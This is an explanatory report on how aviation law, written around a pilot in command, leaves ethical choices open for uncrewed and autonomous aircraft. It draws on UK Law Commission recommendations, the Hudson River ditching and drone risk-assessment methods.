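# Aircraft that fly without a pilot: the ethical decisions that airworthiness and legal compliance leave open

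## How aviation law relies on a pilot, and what flies without one today

An uncrewed aircraft has no pilot on board, though it may carry passengers. The term covers small delivery drones, cargo planes and electric air taxis. Usually a person on the ground watches the flight and can step in. Engineers are also working towards flights in which nobody could step in. On those flights, every decision in the air would follow from choices that designers, operators and regulators made before take-off. Aviation law has detailed rules on whether an uncrewed aircraft is fit to fly, but far fewer on how it should choose when every option might hurt someone, because until now a pilot has made that choice.

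Suppose an air taxi with two passengers is crossing a city when a battery fault cuts its power. It can stay up for about a minute. It can reach either a riverside park, where the ground is firm but a few dozen people are sitting on the grass, or the river, which is empty but where the passengers may drown. Neither passenger can fly the aircraft, and nobody on the ground can take control. A rule in the aircraft's software will therefore determine where it goes, and possibly nobody wrote that rule with parks and rivers in mind. If a pilot were aboard, the decision would clearly be the pilot's.

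### The layers of regulation

The common source of aviation law is the Chicago Convention of 1944, a treaty that almost every state has ratified. It set up the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency that writes global standards but does not enforce them. States turn the standards into their own law, which is applied by national regulators such as the Civil Aviation Authority (CAA) in the UK and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) in the United States. The Law Commission's *Aviation autonomy* (2024), a consultation paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, describes these layers.

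One layer of the law covers the aircraft's design. A manufacturer must show the regulator that a new type of aircraft meets an agreed set of technical criteria, called its certification basis. Most of these criteria already exist for large aeroplanes and small helicopters, and the regulator can write special conditions to fill the gaps for a novel aircraft, as the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) did for air taxis that take off vertically. A design that passes receives a type certificate, and each aircraft built to it needs its own certificate of airworthiness. The companies that design and build the aircraft are responsible for this layer, and they need the regulator's approval before they can apply for certification.

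Aircraft wear out, so a second set of rules covers continuing airworthiness. The owner is responsible for ensuring that the aircraft is properly maintained, its emergency equipment works and its certificate is valid. If a defect is found, the regulator can order inspections or ground all aircraft of that type.

Other rules govern people and companies. Pilots and air traffic controllers need licences. The operator, the person or company that runs the flights, needs its own certificate to carry the public commercially and is responsible for staffing, maintenance and insurance. The rules of the air apply to every aircraft in flight and cover right of way, minimum heights, signals and emergencies. The pilot in command is responsible for following them, and breaking them is a criminal offence in the UK.

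ICAO defines an aircraft as airworthy if it matches the design that the regulator approved and is fit to operate safely. Both conditions concern the machine. The Law Commission points out that regulators certify today's aircraft on the assumption that humans will operate them. A type certificate therefore does not need to cover the choice between the park and the river, which a pilot on board will make.

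Uncrewed aircraft fit into this system only in part. UK and EU law sorts their flights into three categories by risk. "Open" flights are low-risk and need no prior permission, "specific" flights need the regulator's authorisation after a risk assessment, and "certified" flights are the most demanding and include any flight with passengers, such as an uncrewed air taxi. Yet the Law Commission's *Aviation Autonomy* (2026), the summary of the final report from the same review, records that the UK has no certification specifications for uncrewed aircraft, so an air taxi has no definite standard to be certified against. ICAO standards specifically for the airworthiness of remotely piloted aircraft apply from 26 November 2026, and the Law Commission expects the UK to adopt them, but they assume that the aircraft has a remote pilot.

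### The pilot in command

ICAO's *Rules of the Air* (2024), Annex 2 to the Chicago Convention, defines the pilot in command as the pilot whom the operator (or, in general aviation, the owner) designates as being in command and "charged with the safe conduct of a flight". That person is responsible for following the rules of the air "whether manipulating the controls or not", so switching on an autopilot does not transfer the responsibility.

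Much of the pilot in command's job comes before the aircraft moves. The pilot must study the weather, work out the fuel and plan an alternative in case the flight cannot go as planned. Under UK and EU law, the pilot must also be satisfied that the aircraft is airworthy, its weight and balance are within limits and its baggage is secured. In the air, the pilot is responsible for the passengers as well as the aircraft, including seat belts and disruptive behaviour. For specialised operations such as surveying or crop spraying, the CAA's *SPO.GEN.107 Pilot-in-command responsibilities and authority* also makes the pilot responsible for starting, continuing, ending or diverting the flight in the interest of safety.

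These duties come with unusual power. Under the ICAO rules, the pilot in command has "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats that sentence word for word, and the UK kept it after leaving the EU. In the US, eCFR's *§ 91.3 Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* makes the pilot in command the final authority on the aircraft's operation and "directly responsible for" it.

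The pilot in command's authority extends to breaking the rules. ICAO allows a departure from the rules of the air only where it is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety", while the American rule permits the pilot to deviate "to the extent required to meet that emergency". The regulation at the root of UK and EU aviation safety law imposes a duty instead of granting permission. In an emergency that endangers the aircraft or the people on board, the pilot in command must take any action that he or she "considers necessary" in the interest of safety. An engineer who wanted to build this rule into software would have to find a substitute for the pilot's judgement.

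### Where remote piloting ends

UK law adopted the EU's rules on uncrewed aircraft, which divide all such flights into two kinds according to whether a remote pilot can intervene. A remote pilot is a natural person (a human being, not a company) who is responsible for conducting the flight safely. The remote pilot may work the controls by hand, or may monitor the aircraft's course while it flies itself, "remaining able to intervene and change its course at any time". An operation is autonomous only if the aircraft "operates without the remote pilot being able to intervene".

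Whether a flight is remotely piloted or autonomous therefore depends on what the person overseeing it is able to do. Someone who watches on a screen as aircraft taxi, take off, navigate and land by themselves is a remote pilot, even if they never touch a control, as long as they have a working override. Without a working override, the same flight would be autonomous. Canadian law makes much the same distinction.

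Engineers tend to use "autonomous" differently. Many call a system autonomous if it can evaluate data, choose among several actions and carry out its choice without help. Some also require it to cope with situations that nobody programmed it for. An aircraft can easily be autonomous in that sense and remotely piloted in law, which causes a good deal of confusion in news reports.

Some of those who responded to the Law Commission wanted a new legal role, the "flight supervisor", for people who oversee several automatic aircraft at once. The Commission declined to create one, and Recommendation 1 of its final report, published on 20 May 2026, is to keep the existing definition of remote pilot. In the Commission's view, a supervisor who can override an automatic flight, even if only by exception, already meets that definition. It decided this partly because nobody could yet say how the two roles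 would differ, and because the existing one fits both current UK law and the Chicago Convention. The Commission also wanted to make clear who carries the duties. A remote pilot's responsibilities should match those of a pilot in command, and where there is no remote pilot, responsibility moves towards the operator.

The definition is clear, but it puts a person who watches one aircraft and has a minute to think in the same class as a person who watches a dozen and has four seconds, because both count in law as able to intervene. The Commission did not propose a maximum number of aircraft per pilot and left the CAA to decide case by case.

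Radio links fail, so virtually all remotely piloted aircraft carry enough automation to manage on their own for a while. According to the official guidance on the UK regulation, a pre-programmed emergency procedure, such as an automatic return home after a lost link, does not make the operation autonomous. The Law Commission reads the definition of an autonomous operation as applying to whole operations rather than to phases of a flight. If an air taxi's battery fails over a city while the link is down, the aircraft therefore still has a remote pilot in law, even though nobody can intervene.

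### What flies in late 2026

Two things that headlines run together need separating here: having no pilot on board, and having no one able to intervene.

Much of the recent American news concerns the Cessna Caravan, an ordinary single-engine turboprop that several companies have fitted with automatic flight systems. In *Look, Ma, no pilot*, Komando (2026) reported in September that Joby Aviation had flown one 3,199 miles from California to North Carolina over eight days, with stops in Fort Worth and South Carolina. According to the report, a computer controlled the aircraft from taxi to landing and no pilot was on board. This brief consumer-technology item is rather weak evidence even for the claim about the pilot, and it does not mention whether anyone on the ground could have taken over.

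A month later, Daleo (2026), in *Autonomous Cessna Flies in New Mexico Under Federal Program*, described a Caravan that Reliable Robotics had begun operating at Albuquerque's main airport, amid civil and military traffic. The company says the aircraft taxied, took off and landed autonomously. The flights are part of a three-year federal programme that gathers data for the FAA's future certification standards. "Autonomously" here describes only how the aircraft moved, but the legal category depends on whether a person sat in the cockpit or watched from elsewhere, ready to override the system.

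Both aircraft flew in the United States, where the UK and EU definitions do not apply. The FAA defines an unmanned aircraft as one where nobody can intervene directly "from within or on the aircraft", but does not specify what people on the ground can do. In its 2023 plan for urban air taxis, the agency expected a remote pilot in command even once such services are mature.

The answer is clearer for two passenger aircraft, at least as the Law Commission described their designs in early 2024. By then EHang, a Chinese company, had made many test flights of uncrewed passenger-carrying aircraft, some in Spain. The special condition for its EH216-S, which sets the airworthiness requirements for that model, makes clear that remote crew can intervene where necessary. The EH216-S is remotely piloted, and nobody on board flies it.

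In a plan published with Boeing in 2023, Wisk proposes to automate the piloting of its air taxi and to put "multi-vehicle supervisors" in a control centre, each in charge of several aircraft. The plan states that these supervisors "will not function as a remote pilot", but it also gives them the ability and the authority to override any aircraft under their control throughout the flight. That power would make them remote pilots under the UK definition, with a remote pilot's responsibilities.

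The same test applies to each delivery drone service. If an employee monitoring several drones can order one to turn back or land, its flight is remotely piloted, even if it follows its route without help. UK law does not allow autonomous operations in the open category, so a company that wanted to remove the override would first need the CAA's authorisation. The evidence on current drones is general. In guidance from December 2022, the CAA wrote that it knew of no uncrewed aircraft that met its own, more demanding description of "autonomous", which includes detecting and recovering from faults and flying at least as safely as a system with continuous human involvement. In May 2026, the Law Commission still did not expect autonomous flight in the medium term.

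None of these aircraft is known to be autonomous in the legal sense. The EHang and Wisk designs clearly are not. The published facts do not settle whether the two Caravans are, though it would be surprising if a company flew across a continent with no way to intervene. EASA's 2023 roadmap put fully autonomous flight after 2050, which is a forecast about what regulators will approve as much as about what engineers can build. The case of the air taxi over the city could arise sooner, because a lost link is enough to leave the aircraft without a pilot who can intervene.

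### Airworthy, lawful, defensible

Suppose the air taxi comes down in the park and injures four people. Investigators will want to know whether it was airworthy, and they can find out from the design data, the maintenance records and the wreckage. The battery failure alone does not prove that the aircraft was unairworthy, because airworthy means acceptably safe, and an acceptably safe aircraft can still fail.

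They will also ask whether the flight was lawful, which depends on whether the operator held the right certificate and authorisation and whether the aircraft followed the applicable rules of the air. This is separate from airworthiness, since a sound aircraft can fly unlawfully through closed airspace. A flight can also be lawful while the aircraft is still being certified. The New Mexico programme, for example, aims to let companies start commercial services such as regional cargo before their systems have certification.

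Even if both answers are yes, neither the type certificate nor the operator's authorisation settles whether it was defensible to choose the park, with its few dozen people, over the river and the risk to two passengers. A pilot who had broken a rule to reach the park could explain why, and in the United States the FAA can require a written report. Any reasons for the air taxi's choice lie in a design decision made years before, and perhaps nobody wrote them down.

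## Where rules written for a pilot leave decisions open

Many of the rules of the air would be easy to program. Minimum cruising levels are specified in metres and feet. A pilot may not take off while ice or any other deposit could affect how the aircraft handles, and must check at regular intervals that enough fuel remains to reach a usable airfield with the planned reserve. The Law Commission suggested in chapter 5 of its 2024 consultation paper that sensors, automation and ground staff might take over duties like these. Other rules specify what the pilot must achieve but not how, much as road traffic law requires "due care and attention" from a driver. The Law Commission concluded in chapter 11 of its 2026 final report that many rules rely on human judgement, pilot discretion or voice procedures, which makes them incompatible with fully autonomous flight.

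### Permission to break the rules

A pilot's widest discretion is the power to depart from the rules of the air where it is "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". Suppose ice is building up on an aircraft's wings over a town, and the pilot could melt it by descending into warmer air below the minimum height. The descent would make the passengers safer and the townspeople slightly less safe. The rule does not specify whose safety counts for more, or how likely a crash must be before the descent becomes necessary. The pilot decides both on the spot, probably without putting either into words.

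The Law Commission treats what is absolutely necessary as a question of fact and degree. A programmer would have to foresee the situations an aircraft might face, work out how each rule and its exceptions apply in them, and find a formal expression for "human discretion and personal value judgements". Foreseeing the situations may be less difficult than it sounds, because software can compare the likely results of several manoeuvres without a separate instruction for every emergency. But somebody must still decide how the software scores those results, and whoever does so makes a value judgement when weighing risk to passengers against risk to townspeople.

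More detailed guidance can still leave the decision to the pilot, even when the aircraft is in danger. Under the guidance on the UK rules, a pilot whose aircraft suddenly loses cabin pressure and has to descend should stay on the assigned route unless that would endanger the aircraft, "in which case navigate as deemed appropriate by the pilot".

The Law Commission asked consultees whether uncrewed aircraft should have the same freedom as a pilot in emergencies or should follow a comprehensive set of prescribed responses. In earlier work on self-driving cars, it and the Scottish Law Commission had asked whether a car should be able to mount the pavement, which is illegal, to avoid an accident. Only 52% of respondents said yes. Those in favour wanted the car to have every option a human driver has, while opponents worried about people outside the car. The two Commissions decided that it would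 be difficult to set hard rules for such cases.

### Danger to others, and height enough to land

Dubot's *Integrating civil unmanned aircraft operating autonomously in non-segregated airspace*, a 2012 paper from the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, paraphrases two more rules that protect people on the ground. An aircraft must not endanger people or property in any phase of flight, and over a congested area it must fly high enough to make an emergency landing without hurting anyone below.

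Pilots read the duty not to endanger as a duty not to create more danger than the flight justifies. Taken literally, the duty would ground every aircraft, since any flight over people puts them in some danger. When pilots apply it, they draw on a sense of what is normal for the weather, the state of the aircraft and the reason for the trip. An air ambulance pilot may reasonably accept a landing site that a sightseeing pilot should refuse.

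Applying the height rule means working out how far an aircraft can glide and whether it could land safely anywhere within that range. *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), an accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board, cites an airliner checklist that gives a gliding range of up to about 2.5 miles for every 1,000 feet of height in still air. From 1,000 feet, that puts roughly 20 square miles within reach, before any allowance for turns. A computer can calculate this area faster than a pilot can, but judging whether any place in it is suitable is harder. A school field that is a good landing place at six in the morning may be full of children at noon, and a pilot can usually tell by looking out of the window. An uncrewed aircraft would need current information about who is on the field, and a threshold below which the chance of hitting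 someone is treated as zero.

### Right of way for an aircraft in trouble

The basic right-of-way rules are few and simple. Two aircraft meeting head-on each turn right. When two converge at about the same level, the one that has the other on its right gives way. Powered aircraft give way to airships, gliders and balloons. To apply these rules, an uncrewed aircraft mainly has to recognise what it has met, which is an engineering problem.

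Dubot paraphrases the rule as giving an aircraft in distress priority over everyone else. Under the UK rules, a pilot who is aware that another aircraft cannot manoeuvre properly must give way to it. A pilot may become aware of this from a strained voice on the radio, a trail of smoke or an odd flight path, and often acts on a suspicion. For an aircraft flown by software, someone must decide how strong the suspicion has to be before the aircraft gives way. Giving way too readily will disturb other traffic and may turn the aircraft into the path of a third, but waiting for confirmation may mean it moves too late.

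The rule also doesn't specify which aircraft should land first when two in distress are heading for the same runway. Human pilots and a controller would compare fuel, damage and injuries and agree on who can wait. An uncrewed aircraft cannot simply claim priority, because some distress signals are for use only in "grave and imminent danger", and its software would have to assess whether the situation is that serious.

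### Spoken exchanges

In nearly all controlled airspace, an aircraft must be "capable of establishing air-ground voice communications" with air traffic controllers. Pilots must also report severe turbulence, icing and thunderstorms by voice, and understand the hand signals that ground staff use to guide aircraft. A military aircraft that intercepts them signals them to follow by rocking its wings and flashing its lights at irregular intervals. Pilots must recognise this signal and reply in the same way.

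In 2020 NASA proposed "digital flight rules", under which aircraft would exchange their positions and planned routes as data. The Law Commission thought this would partly solve the problems of communication and right of way, though NASA gave no date for adopting the rules.

Pilots sometimes refuse a controller's instruction by saying "unable". Software could send the same refusal over a data link, but it would still need grounds for concluding that the controller's plan is worse than its own.

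### The Hudson River ditching

The captain of US Airways flight 1549 refused a controller's plan twice within half a minute. On 15 January 2009, his Airbus A320, with 155 people on board, hit a flock of birds 2,800 feet above the ground, about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York. Both engines lost almost all their thrust. According to the NTSB, the captain took the controls 12 seconds after the strike and soon radioed that they were turning back. When the controller offered a runway at LaGuardia, 54 seconds after the strike, he replied that they were unable and might end up in the Hudson River. He then asked about Teterboro, an airport in New Jersey, but rejected it too. The aircraft landed on the river about three and a half minutes after hitting the birds. Everyone survived, five with serious injuries.

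The captain later described a turn towards LaGuardia as an "irrevocable choice", because the aircraft would have nowhere else to go if it fell short. Before committing to a runway, he wanted to be sure he could reach it, line up with it, stay on it and touch down gently enough for people to survive. The river was "long enough, smooth enough, and wide enough". He gave up the chance of an undamaged landing for a bad one he was confident he could manage. The investigators added that a direct return would have taken the aircraft across Manhattan and put people on the ground at risk. The captain had no figure for that risk and could not have calculated one in the time he had.

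The captain could not have relied on the written procedure to make this decision. Airbus had designed its checklist for a double engine failure above 20,000 feet, where such failures are most likely, and had not considered one for low altitude. One step required an airspeed of 300 knots to restart the engines, but the aircraft never exceeded 214. The crew got through about a third of the three pages and never reached the part on ditching. The captain had also started the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that generates electricity, well before the checklist called for it. The flight computers stayed in their normal mode only because he did this early. In that mode they automatically protect the aircraft against a stall, which helped to save the flight.

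Afterwards, pilots tried to reach an airport in a simulator. Eight of the 15 usable runs ended in a successful landing, all after an immediate turn. The one run that included a 35-second delay, to give the crew a realistic time to understand the failure and choose a course, was unsuccessful. A single run is weak evidence, but it supports the captain's judgement, and the NTSB concluded that landing on the river gave those on board the best chance of survival.

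A computer might not need 35 seconds to recognise the damage and turn back. If it had turned at once, the simulator results suggest roughly even odds of reaching a runway or coming down short of one in a crowded city. The crew never had to decide whether those odds were good enough, because the opportunity had gone by the time they understood the failure, but a faster system would have to. An instruction to land on a runway whenever one is within gliding range would send the aircraft back across Manhattan, a consequence its author might never have considered.

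To choose well, the system would have needed information on whether the engines would restart, how much height each turn would lose, how many people were under each path and the odds of surviving on the water. The first officer spent 30 to 40 seconds trying to restart the engines because he could not tell how badly they were damaged. If the system had relied on the certification data for the odds of surviving on the water, it would have rated the river safer than it was. The A320's ditching certification assumed a very shallow descent of about half a degree, and the FAA had approved it without determining whether pilots could achieve this with no engine thrust. In 11 of 12 simulated attempts, pilots came down more steeply, as the captain had. The impact of the actual ditching damaged the fuselage and made the rear rafts unusable. The forward rafts were on board only because this particular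 aircraft happened to carry equipment for long flights over water, and rescuers happened to be close by.

Pilots also sometimes use their discretion badly. In 2010 the pilots of a light aircraft ditched in the River Derwent in Derbyshire after their engine failed. According to the Law Commission, British investigators concluded that a field just beyond the river would have been safer. An aircraft programmed to prefer rivers because of the Hudson landing would have made the same mistake.

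### Recommendation 25: a duty becomes a design requirement

At present, the operator of an autonomous flight in the "specific" category must allocate certain duties that would otherwise belong to the remote pilot. The Law Commission thought it would be difficult to give these duties to a particular person when nobody can intervene. In Recommendation 25 of its final report, the Commission proposed requiring the operator to use an aircraft that can carry them out by itself.

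Such an aircraft must be able to keep within the limits of its authorisation, obey restrictions on where it may fly and follow the operator's procedures. It must stay away from emergency services at work unless they allow it in, and avoid any risk of collision with crewed aircraft. It must end a flight when continuing "may pose a risk" to other aircraft, people, animals, the environment or property.

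A court or regulator applies a pilot's duty after the event, by asking whether the pilot acted sensibly in the circumstances. When the same wording becomes a design requirement, it needs a definite meaning before the first flight, because someone must show that the aircraft meets it. Almost any flight "may pose a risk" to something. A remote pilot can interpret that phrase with common sense, but an engineer has to replace it with a number or a test, and the recommendation includes neither.

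The list of things to protect is not ranked. Suppose one of a drone's motors begins to fail while it is inspecting a power line. The drone can come down on a lane where someone is cycling, in a paddock with three horses, or in a reservoir, where its battery may leak. Most people would protect the cyclist first, and an operator would probably program the drone to do so. But a ranking by kind doesn't account for how likely each harm is. If the chance of hitting the cyclist is one in a hundred thousand and the drone is almost certain to kill a horse in the paddock, many people would hesitate to choose the paddock. The recommendation leaves whoever writes the software to decide how to weigh the likelihood of harm against who or what would be harmed.

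Stopping a flight can also do harm. Suppose the same drone is over a motorway when its battery gives a warning. If it lands immediately, it will certainly come down in the traffic, but if it flies on for twenty seconds, it will reach an empty verge, with a small chance of falling into the traffic on the way. Any competent pilot would carry on to the verge. Continuing poses a risk, however, so on a literal reading the aircraft must stop. A regulator would surely read "discontinue" to include a short flight to a better landing place. The aircraft would then need a rule for how far it may go and what risk it may impose on the way. The verge might also lie inside a restricted area, or beside a crash that firefighters are attending. A pilot could rely on the power to depart from the rules, but none of the five capabilities in Recommendation 25 corresponds to it.

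The answers would probably end up in the operator's procedures, which the aircraft must be able to follow. The CAA could insist that those procedures rank the possible harms, but the recommendation does not require it to.

Recommendation 25 does not cover air taxis either. The law contains no operational requirements on autonomous flight in the "certified" category, and the Commission found too much uncertainty to propose any formally. For air taxis with a remote pilot, it did propose that operators have procedures for any "reasonably foreseeable" emergency, but it declined to extend this to unforeseeable ones, according to Unmanned Airspace's *UK Law Commission publishes recommendations on law changes to drone/eVTOL autonomous operations*, a trade press report from 2026. That limit is sensible enough when a pilot can deal with the unforeseen. But companies can overlook emergencies that seem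 obvious in hindsight, as Airbus did with a double engine failure soon after take-off. In an overlooked emergency, an aircraft with no pilot would follow instructions written for a different one.

### Recommendation 6: when control changes hands

An aircraft might fly autonomously over open country and have a remote pilot over a city. The UK regulation on uncrewed aircraft does not address switching between the two, and the Law Commission found that regulators and industry had hardly discussed it. The Commission therefore did not recommend allowing it. Under Recommendation 6, if the government decides to allow switching, the regulations should set out the conditions for a transfer and who is legally responsible before, during and after it.

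That would help investigators find the responsible person, but the people who draft the conditions would still face a hard decision about whether to allow a handover during an emergency. Suppose the air taxi's battery fails five seconds before a planned handover. If the handover goes ahead, the remote pilot takes over with perhaps a minute left and has to work out from a screen what is happening. The Hudson captain, who had felt and heard the birds strike, took most of a minute to conclude that he might not reach an airport. If the conditions forbid the handover, the software keeps control and its built-in priorities determine where the aircraft comes down. Neither arrangement is obviously right, and a sensible condition might depend on how much time is left, which the aircraft would have to estimate.

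A lost link raises the same difficulty, even when nobody planned to switch to autonomous flight. The flight is still legally remotely piloted. Recommendation 6 deals with transfers that the regulations permit, so it probably does not cover a lost link, even though that is the most likely way for a remotely piloted aircraft to end up flying on its own.

### What the newer rules reach

Aviation law has long been a poor fit for uncrewed aircraft. Dubot cited an estimate from a 2007 meeting of an FAA research centre that 30% of the rules for crewed aviation applied unchanged to uncrewed aircraft, 54% might apply or need revision, and 16% did not apply. The estimate is now dated, and counting rules is a crude measure because a rule on signal lights counts as much as the power to depart from all the other rules.

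ICAO has since amended Annex 8 of the Chicago Convention to set airworthiness standards for remotely piloted aircraft, and added a new part to Annex 6 that covers their operation. Both apply from the same day in November 2026. The new part of Annex 6 includes requirements on detecting and avoiding other aircraft, setting up and ending the radio link, training, and emergency procedures. The Law Commission expects it to close several gaps in UK law. However, both sets of rules are written for aircraft with a remote pilot, so neither covers how an aircraft should choose when nobody can intervene.

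The EU's 2019 drone regulation, the model for the UK's, has the same weakness, since it leaves the operator of an autonomous flight to allocate duties that assume a human being. The EU's 2024 AI Act adds little for now. It leaves aircraft to aviation law and mostly just requires the European Commission to take the Act's standards for high-risk AI into account when writing new aviation rules.

In the United States, the FAA proposed a rule in August 2025 for routine drone flights beyond the visual line of sight of the person in charge. Under the proposal, highly automated drones would fly without a traditional pilot at the controls, and responsibility would rest mainly with the operating company. Restrictions would be tighter over more densely populated areas. This is a good way to reduce the number of people in danger, but it does not settle which of the remaining people or things a failing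 drone should avoid.

### Does approval of each operation close the gap?

A regulator could fairly object that these examples exaggerate the problem, because no uncrewed aircraft flies under the full rules of the air. Low-risk flights in the "open" category are exempt from them. For the "specific" category, the official guidance lists only a few rules that apply, such as those on collisions, right of way and restricted airspace, and leaves out those on voice communications and signals. The CAA examines each application and can add rules or conditions. On this view, the regulator now exercises any discretion the pilot used to have, and does so before take-off.

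For today's drones, that is largely right. The CAA can require a route over farmland instead of a town, which avoids most of the hard choices. Flights beyond visual line of sight are moving into temporary reserved areas, where air traffic services manage entry. The Law Commission judged the arrangement workable for now, partly because the worst problems with the rules concern autonomous flight, which it does not expect in the medium term.

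An approval determines whether a flight may take place and under what conditions. Unless the application describes what the aircraft will do when every option could hurt someone, the CAA approves that behaviour without having examined it. Two companies could both hold valid authorisations to fly over the same city, even if one protects its passengers first and the other protects people on the ground first. Officials have months to think and can consult experts, unlike a pilot in an emergency, but they cannot know which emergency will occur or who will be on the ground that day. They can therefore only approve a general policy, which someone must first write down.

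In 2024, the Law Commission identified other limits of case-by-case approval. It takes a lot of work for the regulator and the applicant, and companies cannot be sure in advance what conditions they will face. Crewed and uncrewed aircraft are eventually meant to share airspace, and a pilot who meets an uncrewed aircraft must be able to predict whether it will give way. This requires common standards, which separate approvals do not provide.

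In its final report, the Commission recommended that the government set up a forum where regulators, companies and other airspace users would work out how the rules of the air should apply to uncrewed aircraft. The forum could recommend changes but not make them. The government has until May 2027 to say in full which of the report's recommendations it accepts.

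## The view that equal safety and a responsible operator are enough

Many regulators and engineers accept that the rules leave these decisions open but see no need to give the aircraft a code of ethics. They would require uncrewed flights to be as safe as crewed ones and hold the operator responsible for anything that still goes wrong. They argue that a well-engineered aircraft will so rarely have to choose between victims that ranking them beforehand is not worth the effort.

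The law already contains much of this view. Under Article 11 of *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2019/947* (2019), which the UK kept, the risk assessment for a "specific" flight must propose a target level of safety "equivalent to the safety level in manned aviation". Regulators call this an equivalent level of safety, and the Law Commission framed its 2026 recommendations around it. The Law Commission also expects strict liability to continue, which means an air carrier must pay for deaths and injuries among passengers and people on the ground even if it was not at fault. A company whose aircraft come down on crowds will pay heavily, so it has a reason to look for better landing places even if no one gives it a list of moral priorities.

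Equal safety is appealing partly because people can agree on it without agreeing on much else. A passenger's family and a resident under the flight path may never settle whose life the aircraft should protect first, but both can accept that flying should not become more dangerous. Regulators can also express this kind of rule as a rate, so they have long experience with it.

### Safety as a rate

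Under certification guidance for large airliners, a system failure that would cause a catastrophe is acceptable only if engineers expect it no more than about once in a billion flight hours, usually written as 10⁻⁹ per hour. The figure comes from old accident records, in which serious accidents happened about once in a million flight hours. Failed systems caused roughly a tenth of them, or one in ten million hours. Regulators assumed that an airliner has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that rate equally among them, which gives one in a billion hours for each.

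Engineers reach such figures largely through duplication. If one flight computer fails once in 100,000 hours, two independent ones will both fail within the same hour about once in ten billion hours. This calculation holds only if no single event can disable both computers, the way the birds disabled both engines over New York.

Few small drones could meet the airliner standard, and a drone that crashes in an empty field hurts nobody. The Joint Authorities for Rulemaking on Unmanned Systems (JARUS), a group of national regulators and drone companies that writes common guidance, therefore set targets for the harm that drones do to others. Its *Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA) Main Body* (2024) allows less than one death on the ground per million flight hours. The limit for collisions with crewed aircraft is one per ten million flight hours where pilots are mainly responsible for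 keeping apart, and one per billion where air traffic control separates them. JARUS considered these rates socially acceptable and chose them so that drones would pose no more risk to uninvolved people than crewed aircraft do.

A company with 1,000 drones, each flying 2,000 hours a year, would fly two million hours in total. The target would allow it just under two deaths on the ground every year.

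The method counts only deaths among people who take no part in the operation. It does not cover the carriage of passengers. It also excludes injuries, privacy and environmental damage, though a regulator may consider these separately.

### One drone flight through the assessment

EASA's *Annex to ED Decision 2025/018/R* (2025) incorporates the JARUS method into EU guidance, and the UK CAA's *AMC1 to Article 11 Conducting a UK Specific Operation Risk Assessment* adapts it for Britain. A made-up delivery flight shows how the method works. The drone has a wingspan of 2.5 metres and a top speed of 30 metres per second. It flies below 500 feet in uncontrolled airspace, out of its remote pilot's sight. Most of the route crosses farmland, but the last stretch crosses a town with 4,000 people per square kilometre.

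The operator starts by finding the ground risk class, a score from 1 to 10 that depends on the drone's size, its top speed and the number of people below. The densest part of the route determines the score, so the farmland doesn't lower it. A drone up to 3 metres across, flying over fewer than 5,000 people per square kilometre, starts in class 6. The same drone would start in class 4 if it flew only over farmland with fewer than 50 people per square kilometre.

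The operator can then lower the score with measures that make a death less likely. Each point removed represents roughly a tenfold cut in risk. If the drone could not break through the roof of an ordinary house, people indoors have some protection and the score drops to 5. A parachute can lower the score by another point, but the UK CAA's *M2* guidance requires such a measure to make the impact less lethal or shrink the area it affects. With test evidence for the parachute, the drone is placed in class 4.

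Next comes the risk of meeting crewed aircraft, graded from a to d. In Britain, uncontrolled airspace starts at c even below 500 feet, because unknown aircraft may turn up there without warning. The operator could bring this down to b by, for example, restricting when and where it flies. The two scores together give an assurance level from I to VI, which determines how much the operator has to prove. The relevant part of the table is small:

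| Final ground risk class | Air risk b | Air risk c |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | III | IV |
| 5 | IV | IV |
| 6 | V | V |

The protection that roofs provide lowered the required level from V to IV. At air risk c, the drone needs level IV whether it is in class 4 or class 5, so the parachute doesn't lower the requirement further, even though it should make a death about ten times less likely. The parachute would lower the level only if the operator also reduced the air risk to b. An operator who cared only about compliance might leave it off.

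An operator at Level IV must meet 17 safety objectives. An independent body must check four of them: the operator's competence, its procedures, the outside services it relies on, and the drone's ability to cope with bad weather. The operator must supply evidence for another twelve and only has to declare that it meets the last, which covers design standards for essential components. The operator also needs a way to detect and avoid other aircraft.

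Finally, the operator considers what happens if the drone flies away. In three minutes at full speed it would cover 5.4 kilometres, so the operator works out the population within that distance, using the average here because a runaway drone could head in any direction. At level IV, the lowest grade of containment is enough unless a crowd of more than 400,000 gathers within a kilometre of the route.

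The CAA authorises the flights if it accepts the evidence, without calculating this operator's expected deaths per million hours. The UK guidance treats any application that uses the method as meeting the target, while the CAA is working with JARUS to validate the method's assumptions using newer accident data. "Equivalent" therefore describes what the method is meant to achieve, and nobody has yet measured whether it does.

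The UK CAA's *Decision to amend and adopt revised Acceptable Means of Compliance* (2026) updated the British guidance in July. According to Unmanned Airspace's *UK CAA publishes new AMC and GM for implementing the UK SORA*, the changes mostly concern evidence and calculation, including recognised standards for parachutes. An operator can now start in a lower ground risk class if software or a mechanical limit caps the drone's speed. The summary mentions no change to the tables.

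None of the 17 objectives concerns where a failing drone should come down. The closest is the objective on procedures, which must cover emergencies. JARUS describes loss of control as a state in which the outcome "highly relies on providence", and the emergency procedures must then restore control or "minimize hazards until the flight has ended". Whoever writes those procedures decides which hazards to minimise first.

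Supporters of the method can fairly answer that most of the safety comes earlier. A quieter route, a strong roof and a parachute each cut the risk about tenfold, and they work in every emergency, even those nobody foresaw. Choosing well between two landing places in the last ten seconds helps only on the few flights that still have two within reach by then. A regulator with limited staff would probably save more lives by requiring better parachutes than by reviewing an operator's moral priorities.

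### Designing the dilemma out

Luuk van Dijk is the founder of Daedalean, a Swiss company that develops flight control systems for self-flying aircraft. In FLYING Magazine's *How Will Self-Flying Aircraft Make Ethical Choices?*, he objects to any system that has to choose "every time it lands, who to kill". He points out that human pilots rarely get to weigh two bad options. He thinks a machine has an advantage because it "can have a plan ready if something were to happen now", whereas a pilot must notice the fault, go through a checklist and think of options.

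The idea is easy to apply to the air taxi with a minute of power left. At 50 metres per second it can cover at most 3 kilometres, less whatever it needs for turning and landing. Before take-off, the operator could reject any route that goes further than that from an empty landing pad. In flight, the computer would keep recalculating which pads it could still reach. If the battery failed, the aircraft would turn towards a pad it had already selected, without the delay that the Hudson crew needed to understand what had happened, and would not have to consider landing in the park or the river.

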